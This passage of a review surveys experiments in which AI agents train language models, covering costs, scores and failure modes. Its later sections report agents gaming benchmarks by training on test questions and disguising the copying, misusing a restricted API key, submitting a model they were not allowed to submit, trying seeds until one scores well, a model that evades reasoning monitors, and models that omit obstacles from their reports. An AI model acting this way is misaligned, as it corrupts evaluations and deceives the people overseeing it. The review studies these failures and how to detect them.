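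The weakness in logic comes from the large puzzles. Under the original limit of 16,384 tokens, 17.5% of the model's logic answers were cut off, compared with 0.8% for Alibaba's instruct model. The agents tried to fix this by choosing the shortest correct answers for self-distillation, but the share of unfinished answers did not fall. Self-distillation can only reinforce answers that a model already produces, and this model produced hardly any short ones. Of 157 five-by-five puzzles it had solved, only three had a correct answer under 8,000 tokens. Doubling the length limit did not help either, so the model seems to be worse at these puzzles as well as slower.

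Alibaba's reasoning model scores almost 15 points higher on average. It was trained to write long reasoning, but the agents' model also reasons before answering. The comparison is therefore fair, so the agents clearly had not reached the limit of what a model of this size can do.

#### Where the data came from

The agents did not call a teacher model, but much of their data came indirectly from one. Within the first hour, all four chose AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled, a public collection of long worked solutions written by a stronger model. It made up 76% to 87% of the public data in their first mixtures. Some of the final model's ability is therefore due to distillation. Alibaba's developers also distilled their small models from their larger ones.

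None of the agents compared this collection with another source with all else equal. They looked at 43 of the 447 datasets and used 27. At hour 36, one agent noted that every model on the team depended on the same source, so it trained a new model on other data to add variety. That model stalled at about 55 while the team's best was near 62, and the agent dropped it. Zhou and colleagues point out that four copies of the same model start with the same preferences, and they regard this lack of variety as the clearest limit on the agents' research. A team of different models might explore more, but nobody has tested this on the same task.

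As in the studies of data selection, the agents checked the form of the data more carefully than its content. They removed 1,093 examples that the scoring program could not grade and repaired a faulty step that had marked every puzzle as a duplicate. One agent noticed that some of the supposedly correct answers looked "like noise" and planned a filter to remove them, but never ran it.

#### Cost

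The campaign lasted 104 hours and cost about $11,800. Processor time cost about $10,800, at $3.49 an hour, and the agents cost $1,074. The agents spent 87% of their time waiting for jobs to finish and 3.6% reasoning, so a cheaper or faster agent would have saved very little.

The best score passed 60 after the agents had spent about $2,400. The remaining six points cost about $8,000 more, and in that phase the agents mostly merged and refined closely related models. The training steps in the table of stages add up to about 640 processor-hours, a fifth of the 3,086 the campaign used. Most of the rest went to evaluations and to models that contributed nothing to the final one. Someone repeating the published recipe now would avoid most of that extra computation.

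Athanor clearly meets the first standard. It comes close to the second, because the agents' model is as good on average as one that experts post-trained. However, Zhou and colleagues did not compare the compute used for the two models, and the experts' best model of this size is much better. Athanor provides no evidence on the third standard, since a model with 4 billion parameters is far weaker than Opus 5.5. The results also come from a single campaign. The four agents' final models scored about the same, but the agents had shared their work, so these are not four independent successes.

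Athanor was also small in scale. Beam's reinforcement learning alone took about 7 million processor-hours, roughly 2,300 times as many as all of Athanor. At Beam's scale, a team could not afford to try dozens of versions and keep the best. Lambert warns that complete post-training at the frontier is becoming too expensive for most researchers, as pre-training did earlier.

### A larger model, with fewer attempts

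In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) at Amazon entered their agent system in a public NVIDIA contest. Contestants post-train the same 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model to solve puzzles with hidden rules, such as rules for manipulating bits or equations. By June 2026 the system had reached 0.86 on the leaderboard, compared with 0.87 for the best human entry, and was in 8th place among roughly 4,000 entries.

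Shi and colleagues compare the work with automated research on models the size of GPT-2, which have about 124 million parameters. The ratios in their table are rough estimates, not measurements.

| Part of the research | At 124 million parameters | At 30 billion parameters | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to try | Mostly architecture and optimiser settings | Also synthetic data, choice of training method, data mixture and evaluation | About 10 times |
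| Running one trial | Minutes, on a short program | Up to weeks, with a full production system | About 1,000 times |
| Dividing the budget between trials | Feedback in minutes, so an agent can try almost anything | Noisy feedback after hours or days, so it must pick a few ideas | About 100 times |
| Supporting software | One program on one processor | Many processors, with storage, evaluation and recovery from failures | About 100 times |

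The figure for one trial is imprecise. A thousand times Karpathy's five minutes is about three and a half days, which fits the estimate that feedback takes hours or days but not the statement that a training run takes several weeks. The general point still holds. When runs take minutes, an agent can repeat each one until the noise averages out. With a 30-billion-parameter model, each repeat takes days or weeks, so the agent often has to act on a single noisy result.

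The system was designed around this constraint. It worked in four rounds, each with eight identical agents. One agent reran the starting recipe to measure the noise, and the other seven each explored a different kind of change. Every agent started from the same recipe, which people had written and checked, and had no memory of earlier rounds. Another agent then read all the results and planned the next round.

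Shi and colleagues had first tried a team of specialists that passed unfinished work to one another. This failed because variations from earlier steps accumulated until nobody could tell which change had helped. Ning and colleagues had more success using specialists for pre-training, but each of their specialists ran complete trials, which took minutes. Athanor's agents were able to build on one another's models because they ran 255 full evaluations to find out which models were good.

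#### A score that stopped being useful

Between contest submissions, the agents relied on an internal score from the team's own test questions. The score was a good guide at first.

| Round | Internal score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting recipe | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

In the third round, the agents focused on equation puzzles, which looked like the model's weakest area. They raised the internal score on these puzzles from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82 and the overall internal score to a record, but the leaderboard score barely moved. They also tried giving equation puzzles less weight in training. This lowered the internal equation score but not the leaderboard score, so equations were evidently not holding the model back in the contest.

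The plan for the fourth round was therefore to try changes that might lower the internal score but raise the leaderboard score, such as rebalancing the puzzle types and choosing among saved versions of the model by a reweighted score. The internal score fell to 0.89 and the leaderboard score rose to 0.86.

Shi and colleagues present this as a discovery by the system, which found that its own measure was misleading and changed what it was searching for. This ability is useful in a trainer because every stage of training relies on some imperfect score. But people had already written into the system's permanent instructions that the leaderboard took priority over the internal score and that the agents should watch the gap between the two. The agents worked out where the gap came from and what to do about it, which is less than discovering by themselves that a score can mislead. An agent without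 an external score would not have seen the gap.

The evidence that the new plan worked is also weak. The fourth round raised the leaderboard score by 0.01, and by the second round Shi and colleagues had already found too much noise between seeds to trust small gains in the internal score. The system also used the leaderboard score after every round to decide what to try next, so 0.86 is not strictly a held-out score, although Shi and colleagues call it one.

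The result meets the first standard and nearly meets the second, with reservations. The starting recipe already scored 0.80, so the agents contributed 0.06 of the final 0.86. The contest covered one family of puzzles, a much narrower goal than Athanor's six abilities. The paper does not report how much compute the human contestants used, so readers cannot tell whether the comparison was equal.

Shi and colleagues also ran the system on Nemotron models with 120 billion and 550 billion parameters. It completed the whole process at both sizes. There were no human entries to compare the results with, and the researchers claim only that the software works at that scale.

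## Models built largely by automated research

To train a successor, an agent has to filter the corpus, tune the learning rate and post-train the same model, and the result of each stage has to suit the next. Two projects from late 2026 cover most of the process. One is a benchmark with a task for each stage of development, and the other is a model that a company built with its own automated research system.

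### A task for every stage

*Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gave agents six tasks, each with a fixed time limit and only basic starting code. It tested seven language models in Claude Code or Codex, which are harnesses (software through which a model uses tools). Four models ran in both, making 11 agents. The agents had no internet access, and each competed with an established human-built system on the same NVIDIA GB300 processors.

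| Stage | What the agent had to do | Human-built reference | Hours | Processors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Train a language model from random parameters | OLMo 2 recipe | 12 | 4 |
| Midtraining | Prepare a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for a fixed round of reinforcement learning | PRISM data mixture | 12 | 4 |
| Post-training | Build reinforcement-learning software and use it to turn a 30-billion-parameter model into a coding agent | Miles | 12 | 4 |
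| Inference | Write software that serves a 320-billion-parameter model | SGLang | 12 | 4 |
| Harness | Build a harness in which other models write code | Claude Code | 6 | 1 |
| Cluster | Share processors among 28 models | NVIDIA Dynamo | 4 | 16 |

The next table gives the scores of the three proprietary models and of the best agent based on a downloadable model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in Codex. Higher scores are better, except for perplexity, where lower is better.

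| Stage | Measure | Reference | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Perplexity on held-out text | 14.17 | 12.77 | 13.33 | 12.89 | 17.58 |
| Midtraining | Accuracy after reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 31.9% | 17.8% | 20.1% | 15.5% |
| Post-training | Coding tasks solved | 53.9% | 53.3% | 53.0% | 51.7% | 44.2% |
| Inference | Simulated income per processor-hour | $8.18 | $11.52 | $9.70 | $1.47 | Failed |
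| Harness | Average task score | 0.438 | 0.468 | 0.309 | 0.322 | 0.285 |
| Cluster | Requests served completely and on time | 0.460 | 0.510 | 0.392 | 0.318 | 0.469 |
| Overall index | Average ratio to the reference | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

To calculate the overall index, Zhou and colleagues divide each of an agent's scores by the reference's score and average the six ratios. For perplexity, they divide the reference's score by the agent's. A failed task counts as 0, and a ratio has no upper limit. Opus 5.5's midtraining ratio of 1.82 (0.319/0.175) therefore raises its index considerably. Its other five ratios average 1.14.

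Only the first three tasks produce a trained model. On these, Opus 5.5 averages 1.31, Opus 5 1.07 and GPT-6.1 Sol 1.02, so all three roughly match or beat the human-built references.

### How the agents matched the references

In pre-training, Opus 5.5 achieved lower perplexity than the reference with half as many arithmetic operations (about 1.2 × 10^20 against 2.4 × 10^20), so its compute multiplier over the reference recipe is above 2 when measured in operations. The advantage is smaller in processor-hours, because both runs lasted 12 hours and the reference used a lower-precision number format that fits more operations into the same time.

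Opus 5.5 first measured how fast its training program ran, then chose a model size based on that speed. It used Muon instead of AdamW, used half the reference's batch size, and lowered the learning rate to zero over the last 40% of the run. Zhou and colleagues consider these three choices plausible reasons for its lead.

The OLMo 2 recipe was not a strong baseline for so short a run. Its developers designed it for trillions of training tokens, but here it was used with 31 billion. The final decay of the learning rate to zero took up only the last 1.3% of the reference run. Muon was already standard in nanochat, so a human expert preparing for a 12-hour run would probably have made some of the same choices as Opus 5.5.

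Engineering mattered more than network design. The supplied compiler did not support the GB300 processors. The five agents that fixed this ran their training at 795 to 923 trillion operations per second per processor, while the five that did not reached 307 to 513 trillion. All ten agents that produced a model chose an ordinary Transformer without mixture-of-experts layers.

The largest gain was in midtraining. The original Llama model scored 9.5% after the fixed round of reinforcement learning. Midtraining it first on an equal mixture of the 15 supplied datasets raised the score to 11.7%, the human-designed PRISM mixture raised it to 17.5%, and Opus 5.5's training raised it to 31.9%. The reinforcement learning was short and mostly taught the model to format its answers, so the quality of the midtraining made a big difference.

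Opus 5.5 trained the model on long worked solutions with verified answers, formatted like the problems in the next stage. When Opus 5.5's tests showed that the model was writing whole programs where the grader required a single function, it added coding problems that called for single functions. It also tried two ways of lowering the learning rate and kept the one that produced a model that more often finished its answers within the length limit.

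The resulting lead over PRISM came entirely from mathematics and programming. In graduate-level science, none of the models did clearly better than random guessing. Public collections of worked solutions often come from stronger models, so some of the gain may be distillation, as in Athanor.

In post-training, the three proprietary models tied with Miles. The model trained by Opus 5.5 and the Miles model each solved 18 tasks that the other failed. All three proprietary models avoided a rounding error that spoiled some of the other runs. BF16, a common number format, has so few digits that a parameter near 0.01 can change only in steps of about 0.00006, so an update of 0.000001 is lost. Opus 5 raised the learning rate to make the updates larger, while Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol kept a more precise copy of the parameters. Kimi K3 in Claude Code lost almost every update.

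### Failures and luck

Eight of the 66 submissions failed outright, six of them in inference. MiniMax M3 in Codex failed at pre-training because it wrote a malformed command after 53 minutes. The harness treated this as the end of the session and stopped the training before the program had saved a checkpoint.

Other agents finished the task but made their models worse. Three of the midtrained models scored only 3.9% to 5.1% after reinforcement learning, about half the score of the model with no midtraining. Some had learned to imitate long reasoning without learning to finish it. Four agents used at most 4.2 of their 12 hours on this task because they declared the work done too early, misread the clock or ended the session while training was still running. In post-training, one DeepSeek agent submitted a model that had received only one update, and its export program had left out part of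 that update without warning.

The main scores come from single attempts, so some of the wins may be luck. In the harness task, one extra bug fix adds 0.067 points, more than twice Opus 5.5's lead over Claude Code. Zhou and colleagues repeated the inference task with Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, both set to reason less. Counting the original attempt, Opus 5.5 beat SGLang in three of five runs and GPT-6.1 Sol in one of five. GPT-6.1 Sol's other four runs earned between $1.55 and $6.29 per processor-hour.

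A larger project would need several agents, and dividing work among them is a separate skill. When Zhou and colleagues required the main agent to delegate at least five tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol's income on the inference task fell from $9.70 to $2.09. It did not share the processors with its 18 helpers, and it assigned them small changes to the starting code. Working alone, it had replaced that code within an hour. Opus 5.5, at a lower reasoning setting, gave a processor to each helper that wrote fast code, and its income rose from $7.31 to $10.32.

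According to the paper's abstract, Opus 5.5 may have "the skills needed to reach the singularity", by which Zhou and colleagues mean the point at which agents can take full charge of developing their successors. The experiments support a more modest conclusion. Each stage started from a different model, so no model went through the whole process, and an agent that pre-trained a flawed model never had to post-train it. The researchers also supplied the data, and Opus 5.5's pre-training run used about a five-thousandth of the compute used to train Chinchilla. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks are smaller than real self-improvement would require.

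Opus 5.5 therefore meets the second standard, matching experts' recipes on equal hardware, but only at small scale and against published recipes. The benchmark does not test the third standard.

### Flint

In October 2026, Recursive, the company whose system improved Karpathy's training recipe, released Flint, a complete model for writing code on a laptop. According to Recursive's *Introducing Flint*, a few people working with AI agents needed less than four months to make it, and they did not start from an existing model. Flint has 40 billion parameters and uses 2.5 billion of them for each token. Anyone can download it.

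Building a model from scratch is much harder than improving an existing one. DeepReinforce's Ornith-1.0, another recent family of coding models, started from Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 (Willison, *Ornith-1.0*).

Recursive calls its research system the Eureka Machine. The company describes three of the system's contributions to Flint in some detail:

1. **Architecture.** The search started from a design with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active per token. The system tried different widths and arrangements of experts, and chose the design with the best predicted combination of speed and coding ability. It has more parameters in total than the starting design but fewer active ones.
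2. **Quantisation.** After training, the system looked for ways to store each parameter in fewer bits. It stored even the output layer in 4 bits, which developers usually avoid. To recover the lost accuracy, the compressed model trained on its own earlier answers, with the uncompressed model as its teacher. This took nearly half as many training steps as the company's usual method, and the result scores within 0.7 points of the original.
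3. **Processor code.** The system wrote specialised programs for running Flint on Apple and NVIDIA chips. NVIDIA says that this code made Flint 55% faster on its RTX Spark machines, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI*.

A laptop has to read every active parameter from memory for each token it writes. 2.5 billion parameters take up 5 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 1.25 gigabytes at 4 bits. The starting design's 3 billion active parameters would need 1.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, so quantisation contributed much more to Flint's speed than the change in architecture.

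Two of these three contributions came after the main training and made Flint smaller and faster, but not more capable. The architecture search affected what the company trained, although it started from a good design and changed its proportions. Recursive also credits the Eureka Machine with improvements to the data, optimisers, training recipes and infrastructure. These would be the best evidence that the system can train a strong model, but the announcement contains no examples of them or measurements of how much they helped.

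#### How good Flint is

Flint scores 89.7% on SWE-bench Pro v2, a software engineering test, according to *田渊栋创业后首个模型Flint发布* (杨, 2026). In Recursive's comparison, it beats rivals that run on similar hardware, such as Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, on nearly all the coding and instruction-following tests. It also beats some larger models that don't use a mixture of experts on some of the tests.

Recursive claims, more narrowly, that Flint leads mixture-of-experts models with fewer than 50 billion parameters at agentic coding, and rivals dense models with 25 to 40 billion. Flint also runs more than five times as fast as those dense models. The scores are Recursive's own and mainly cover coding and instruction following, the abilities it wanted Flint to have.

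Even so, Flint is stronger evidence than a result on a benchmark like nanochat, because a small team took a competitive model through every stage, from random parameters to software that people can use, and had to make the stages work together.

#### What Recursive has not said

The announcement leaves the division of labour unclear. Constantin's headline describes Flint as built largely by AI, while Recursive says the Eureka Machine "helped develop nearly every part". Recursive does not say which decisions people made, how many of the system's proposals they rejected, or who approved the main training run.

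The announcement also doesn't name the language models that power the Eureka Machine. If they include a leading proprietary model, much of the research skill behind Flint came from outside the company. The announcement doesn't disclose Flint's training data, token count or compute either. Amazon has announced a multi-year computing agreement with Recursive worth $410 million, but that figure is little guide to what Flint cost.

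Without these figures, nobody can calculate a compute multiplier. Flint might have come from an efficient recipe, or from an ordinary one with a lot of compute. If stronger models wrote much of its training data, distillation might explain many of its scores. Recursive also has no comparison between Flint and a model the same people built without the Eureka Machine, which would show how much the system added.

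Flint probably does not outperform the models that helped build it. Recursive warns that Flint may need more guidance than larger proprietary coding models, and advises users to split complex work into small tasks. An automated research system must handle such work with little guidance, so its builders would have good reason to use a larger model. Flint clearly meets the first standard and may meet the second, but there is no evidence that it meets the third.

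### What the frontier laboratories report

The leading laboratories have the models and compute to go further than Recursive, but so far they have mostly described AI assisting their staff.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and called it the company's first model that was "instrumental in creating itself". The team used early versions of the model to debug its training run, manage its deployment, and diagnose test results. This is useful work of the kind an engineer does on a project that other people direct. OpenAI did not report that the model chose its own data, architecture or training method. It also did not estimate how much worse or later the model would have been without this help.

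In March 2026, the Chinese developer MiniMax similarly announced that its model M2.7 could handle 30% to 50% of the workflow of the company's reinforcement-learning researchers. In another experiment, M2.7 revised its own harness over more than 100 rounds and raised an internal score by 30%. The harness is ordinary software outside the model, so these revisions did not change the model's parameters.

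Anthropic has said that Claude generated more than 80% of the company's codebase, according to Machine Heart's *Recursive AI Takes Its First Step*. This does not necessarily mean that Claude produced an equally large share of the progress. If writing code used to take 30% of a project's time and now takes none, the project finishes only about 1.4 times as fast (Amdahl's law). People may still decide what the code should do.

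Google DeepMind's experience fits this. In October 2026 the company reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. But in November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. Both statements could be true if AI contributes a lot to each new model but the work also gets harder, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Kavukcuoglu may also have been using the term more broadly, since it can cover any use of AI in building the next model.

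### Whether each trainer makes a better one

Even a successor that beats its trainer would not guarantee continued improvement. Suppose that it is better by an amount g, and that each later generation's gain is r times the previous one. After n generations, the total gain is

g(1 + r + r² + … + r^(n−1))

If each generation's gain is half the previous one (r = 0.5), the total gain never exceeds twice the first gain, or 2g. If each gain is 1.2 times the previous one (r = 1.2), the total reaches about 26g after ten generations. Progress therefore depends heavily on r. Measuring r takes at least two generations trained under comparable conditions, because only g can be measured from a single successor.

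For the process to continue, a trainer must produce a better model, and that model must also be a better trainer. Singularity-Bench has some evidence that better models are better trainers, since Opus 5.5's index is 1.25 and Opus 5's is 0.80. Nearly half of that difference comes from the inference task, but Opus 5.5 also did better on all three training stages. The comparison does not show that the cycle works without people, because Anthropic's researchers directed the development of both models.

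Frontis-MA1, a 35-billion-parameter model released in 2026, is a more direct attempt to improve a model's research ability. Its developers trained it to do machine-learning engineering through four operations on programs:

- **Draft** writes a first solution.
- **Improve** raises the score of a working solution.
- **Debug** repairs a broken one.
- **Crossover** combines two solutions.

The model learned these four operations first from examples and then through reinforcement learning, with rewards based on the results of running its programs. A search program called OpenMLE-Evo then applies the operations repeatedly to find a good solution.

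The main test was MLE-Bench Lite, a set of 22 past machine-learning competitions. Each attempt had 12 hours on one consumer graphics card limited to 12 gigabytes of memory. The original model won medals in 39.4% of attempts and Frontis-MA1 in 60.6%. These percentages match 26 and 40 medals in 66 attempts, or three attempts per competition. A stronger search program that also drew on lessons from earlier work raised Frontis-MA1's rate to 71.2%. That was better than GPT-5.5 in Codex and close to GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters.

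The developers also measured the effects of the model and the search program separately, using a benchmark of scientific problems kept out of training. They counted the share of problems on which the system matched the best published result. The trained model raised this share from 50% to 70% when the search program was held fixed, and the search program, OpenMLE-Evo, raised it from 20% to 50% when the model was held fixed. The software that people had written around the model was therefore at least as important as the model's new training.

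Frontis-MA1 shows that training can make a model considerably better at machine-learning research, which the cycle requires. But people designed the four operations, the rewards and the training run, and the competitions mostly involve small models that make predictions from images, text or tables. Success in these competitions does not prove that Frontis-MA1 could train a language model. Its developers also did not have it train a successor and compare the two models' research ability.

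Recursive has yet to take the same step. The company wants a research process that improves with each model it produces, and describes Flint as the starting point. In a 2026 talk, Recursive's chief executive, Richard Socher, distinguished between research systems that really improve themselves and short optimisation runs on programs such as nanochat. A direct test would be to run the Eureka Machine twice with the same budget, once with its current models and once with Flint instead, and see which version trains the better model.

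## How these efforts go wrong and how to check a claim

Even a direct test like that can give the wrong answer. An automated search produces hundreds of scores, and its builders usually report the best one. Identical training runs with different seeds give slightly different scores, so the best score usually reflects luck as well as a good recipe.

### Picking the luckiest trial

Suppose an agent tries n changes that have no effect at all, and that seeds alone make the scores vary with a standard deviation σ. On average, the highest score will exceed the recipe's true score by

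σ × E[max(z₁, …, zₙ)]

where each z is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The expected maximum is about 1.5 for 10 draws, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. The best of 100 useless changes therefore looks about 2.5 standard deviations better than it is.

Karpathy's seven identical nanochat runs had CORE scores from 0.251 to 0.268, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.006. If an agent tried 100 useless changes once each, the best would, on average, score about 0.015 above the baseline by chance. That is more than AutoData's largest CORE gain at 1.3 billion parameters. Each run takes about two hours on eight processors, so the 100 runs would use about 1,600 processor-hours.

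Real searches include some useful changes, but luck can still account for most of the apparent gain. Suppose the real effects of the changes average zero and have a standard deviation τ. The share of a measured gain that is real is then, on average,

τ² / (τ² + σ²)

If τ is 0.002 and σ is 0.006, only 10% of the measured gain is real. The best of 100 changes would seem to raise CORE by 0.016 but would really raise it by 0.0016.

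The remedy is to run the winner again with new seeds and ignore the score that got it chosen. Small gains take many repeats to confirm. For an 80% chance of detecting a real gain δ at the usual 5% significance level, the new recipe and the baseline each need about

16(σ/δ)²

runs. The table applies this to nanochat, at $3 per processor-hour.

| Real gain in CORE | Runs of each recipe | Processor-hours for both | Cost |
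|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 4 | 130 | $400 |
| 0.006 | 16 | 510 | $1,500 |
| 0.003 | 64 | 2,050 | $6,100 |

Halving the gain quadruples the cost. Confirming a gain of 0.003 would take more compute than the 100 trials that found it.

Luck also distorts a search that keeps any change that improves the score. A lucky score becomes the new baseline that the next change has to beat, so the agent will reject some real improvements until it reruns the baseline.

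Agents sometimes make the problem worse by trying random seeds until one scores well. The forum post *automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes an experiment in which Claude had to minimise its error on images it had not seen. The instructions warned it not to overfit the validation set, but its last 13 submissions were variations of one algorithm with different seeds. The best of 13 seeds will score about 1.7 standard deviations better than average on the validation set, with no expected improvement on new images. In one case, restarting the agent with a fresh context restored normal research, but it went back to trying seeds when it lost its place on the leaderboard.

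Near-identical entries in an experiment log are one sign of this problem. Another is a score that falls when a model is tested again, as happened to most of the models Athanor's agents re-evaluated.

The results of whole research campaigns also vary between repeats, and repeating a campaign costs far more than repeating a training run. Rank and colleagues ran the leading agents in PostTrainBench three times on all 28 combinations of model and test. Each full repeat with Claude Opus 4.6 cost up to $840 for processors and $600 to $750 for the agent. The standard deviation of the overall score between repeats was 1.8 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.5 points for the older Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 averaged 23.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 21.6%, but three repeats are too few to rule out chance as the reason for the difference. It would take about 14 repeats of each agent to tell which is better.

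Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes the largest public attempt to deal with this variation. It covers 153 autonomous runs on the optimiser track of the NanoGPT contest, with 18 models and several seeds for each. The longest runs took eight days on eight processors, or about 1,500 processor-hours. Most claims about automated research, including those for Athanor and Flint, are each based on a single campaign.

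### Gaming the score

Repeating a run with different seeds helps show whether a result was luck, but it doesn't expose reward hacking, because a trick that fools the evaluator usually works with every seed. PostTrainBench has the most detailed public record of agents reward hacking while training models. Its rules prohibited agents from training on test questions or submitting a model other than the one they had to train. A language model audited each run's code and data, and a run that broke the rules received the base model's score.

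An audit of recently added agents found 23 violations by five of them. The table includes GPT-5.1 Codex Max, which Rank and colleagues had examined earlier, and leaves out one unnamed agent.

| Agent | Overall score | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% | 12 in 84 runs, 8 of them on the programming test |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.6% | None |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 19.7% | Trained on function-calling test questions with three of the four base models |
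| GPT-5.3 Codex | 13.8% to 17.8%, depending on reasoning effort | One substantive violation |
| Kimi K2.5 | 10.3% | Violations on four different tests |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 9.5% | Violations on the science and function-calling tests |

The table gives little support for the correlation Rank and colleagues see between capability and rule-breaking. They point to the best agent, which broke rules most often, but the second-best agent broke none and two of the weakest broke several.

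Opus 4.6 used some of the subtler methods. In one run it copied test problems into the training data and added a suffix to the function names, which made the copying harder to spot. In another it studied which test questions its model got wrong and wrote training examples for those failures. Developers often do something similar with a validation set, but doing it with the final test makes the score useless as a measure of general ability.

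Some violations may have been mistakes. The public copy of the function-calling test has a section labelled "train" that contains the test questions, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max often failed to notice this. Other violations were deliberate. After repeatedly failing to train a working model, Kimi K2.5 submitted the developer's finished model and explained this in a code comment.

Telling agents the rules reduced the cheating but didn't stop it. The agents needed a key to OpenAI's models to run some evaluations, and the instructions prohibited any other use of it. After about two and a half hours, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted in its reasoning that it was not allowed to use the key to generate training data. After about seven hours and several failed attempts, it used the key for that anyway. Rank and colleagues think the rule was probably no longer in the text the agent could see. A technical barrier,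 such as a separate program that holds the key and only runs evaluations, would have been more reliable than a rule.

The automated audit caught many violations, but some were easy to catch. For example, MiniMax M2.5 wrote in a code comment that it was repeating the data to overfit to the test. An agent that left no such comments would be harder to catch, and Rank and colleagues acknowledge that their auditor may miss some violations and flag others that didn't occur.

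Auditors also can't rely on reading an agent's reasoning. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, better than its predecessor at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests. Checking the training data and code directly is safer.

Anthropic reports that the agents in its weak-to-strong experiment also hacked the reward, in ways the researchers had not anticipated. Recursive screens its system's results for such hacks, and it chose its three benchmarks partly because their evaluators can be made resistant to hacking. Few parts of a full training project are as easy to protect. Benchmarks for advice or creative writing, for example, usually rely on another language model to grade the answers, and an agent can learn to produce whatever that model scores highly.

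A test the agent never saw can expose a hack that nobody thought to look for. If training has improved a general ability, scores should rise on both the visible test and a hidden test of the same ability. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used this check in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Their agents post-trained models to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, while preserving general capability. The best methods also worked on a held-out benchmark, so their gains were not limited to the tests the agents could see.

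### Progress that exists only in the agent's reports

An agent that judges its own work may also conclude that it is making progress when it isn't, even without cheating. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) tested this with an agent that repeatedly revised a product for simulated users. The agent and its tools stayed the same, and only the evaluator that accepted or rejected each revision changed.

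The agent rated its revision an improvement in all 54 cycles, but the simulated users' response stayed the same or got worse in 56% of them. When the agent's own rating determined whether a revision was kept, the system accepted every revision, and later ones undid 19% of the best result.

A stronger judge did not solve the problem. Park and Choi gave another judge the full product, the latest changes and a history of its own verdicts, but 44% of the revisions it accepted had made the result worse, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. On a second task, where the product itself contained all the evidence of success, the same judge accepted no false improvements. Its reliability therefore depended on whether it had access to the relevant evidence.

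The best evaluator measured the simulated users' response directly. It worked almost as well when the agent learned only whether a revision had passed, with an average result of 110.0, compared with 113.0 when the agent also saw the numbers. This suggests that a hidden test in model training could guard against overfitting by returning only "accepted" or "rejected", which gives an agent much less information to overfit to.

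The study was a pilot with one agent and simulated users, and it did not involve training models. The closest parallels in training are judgments that can't be made from held-out loss, such as whether a successor gives good advice or whether a stage of work is finished.

Most research ideas fail, so a log in which every step succeeds is a warning sign. The agents may leave failures out of their summaries. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and its sister model, GPT-6.2 Sol, were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. Anyone checking a claim therefore needs the raw results as well as the agent's account of them.

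### Many agents with the same ideas

Running more copies of an agent produces more trials, but not necessarily more ideas. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of proposing a certain useful idea on each attempt. Twenty copies that make one attempt each have a 2% chance of finding it. If a different model has a 5% chance per attempt, twenty copies have a 64% chance.

Such habits were strong in PostTrainBench, where every agent relied mainly on fine-tuning and most later attempts changed the data or settings within that method. Rank and colleagues found that Opus 4.6 typically wrote three to eight or more versions of its training program per task, while GPT-5.3 Codex wrote one or two.

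The models also differed in how they trained. GPT-5.3 Codex almost always used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Gemini 3.1 Pro trained all the parameters in about two thirds of its tasks. A team of different models might therefore try more approaches than the same number of copies of one model.

The clearest sign of narrow search is that agents working separately make the same early choices. Athanor's four agents all picked the same main dataset within an hour. Attempts to widen the search have had modest success. When Kang and colleagues required their data-selection agent to adapt a published method in every attempt, it tried more kinds of approach, but its average score hardly rose. The shared record in Ning and colleagues' study saved compute by stopping agents from repeating one another's mistakes, but it did not make their default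 choices more varied.

*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* argues that the main bottleneck in automated research is generating effective ideas. Its system turns a model's ideas into code, runs the experiments, and uses the results to teach the model to propose better ones. This depends on the experiments being short enough to run in large numbers.

### Choosing what to try

When experiments take weeks, a trainer must judge ideas before testing them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how well models do this for AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals that a researcher confidently scored at least two points apart. For each pair, a model has to pick the one the researcher preferred.

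The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored near 50%, which is what random guessing would give.

Even the 60% may be partly luck. With 92 pairs, the score of a model that guesses has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. If ten models guessed independently, the best would score about 58% on average. Baig and colleagues also warn that the test is too small to rank the models reliably.

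Fable 5 did better, scoring 69%, on 74 pairs in which the proposals addressed different research questions. When both proposals addressed the same question, models seemed to focus too much on how directly each one answered it. This is discouraging for a trainer, which often has to choose between several ways of solving one problem.

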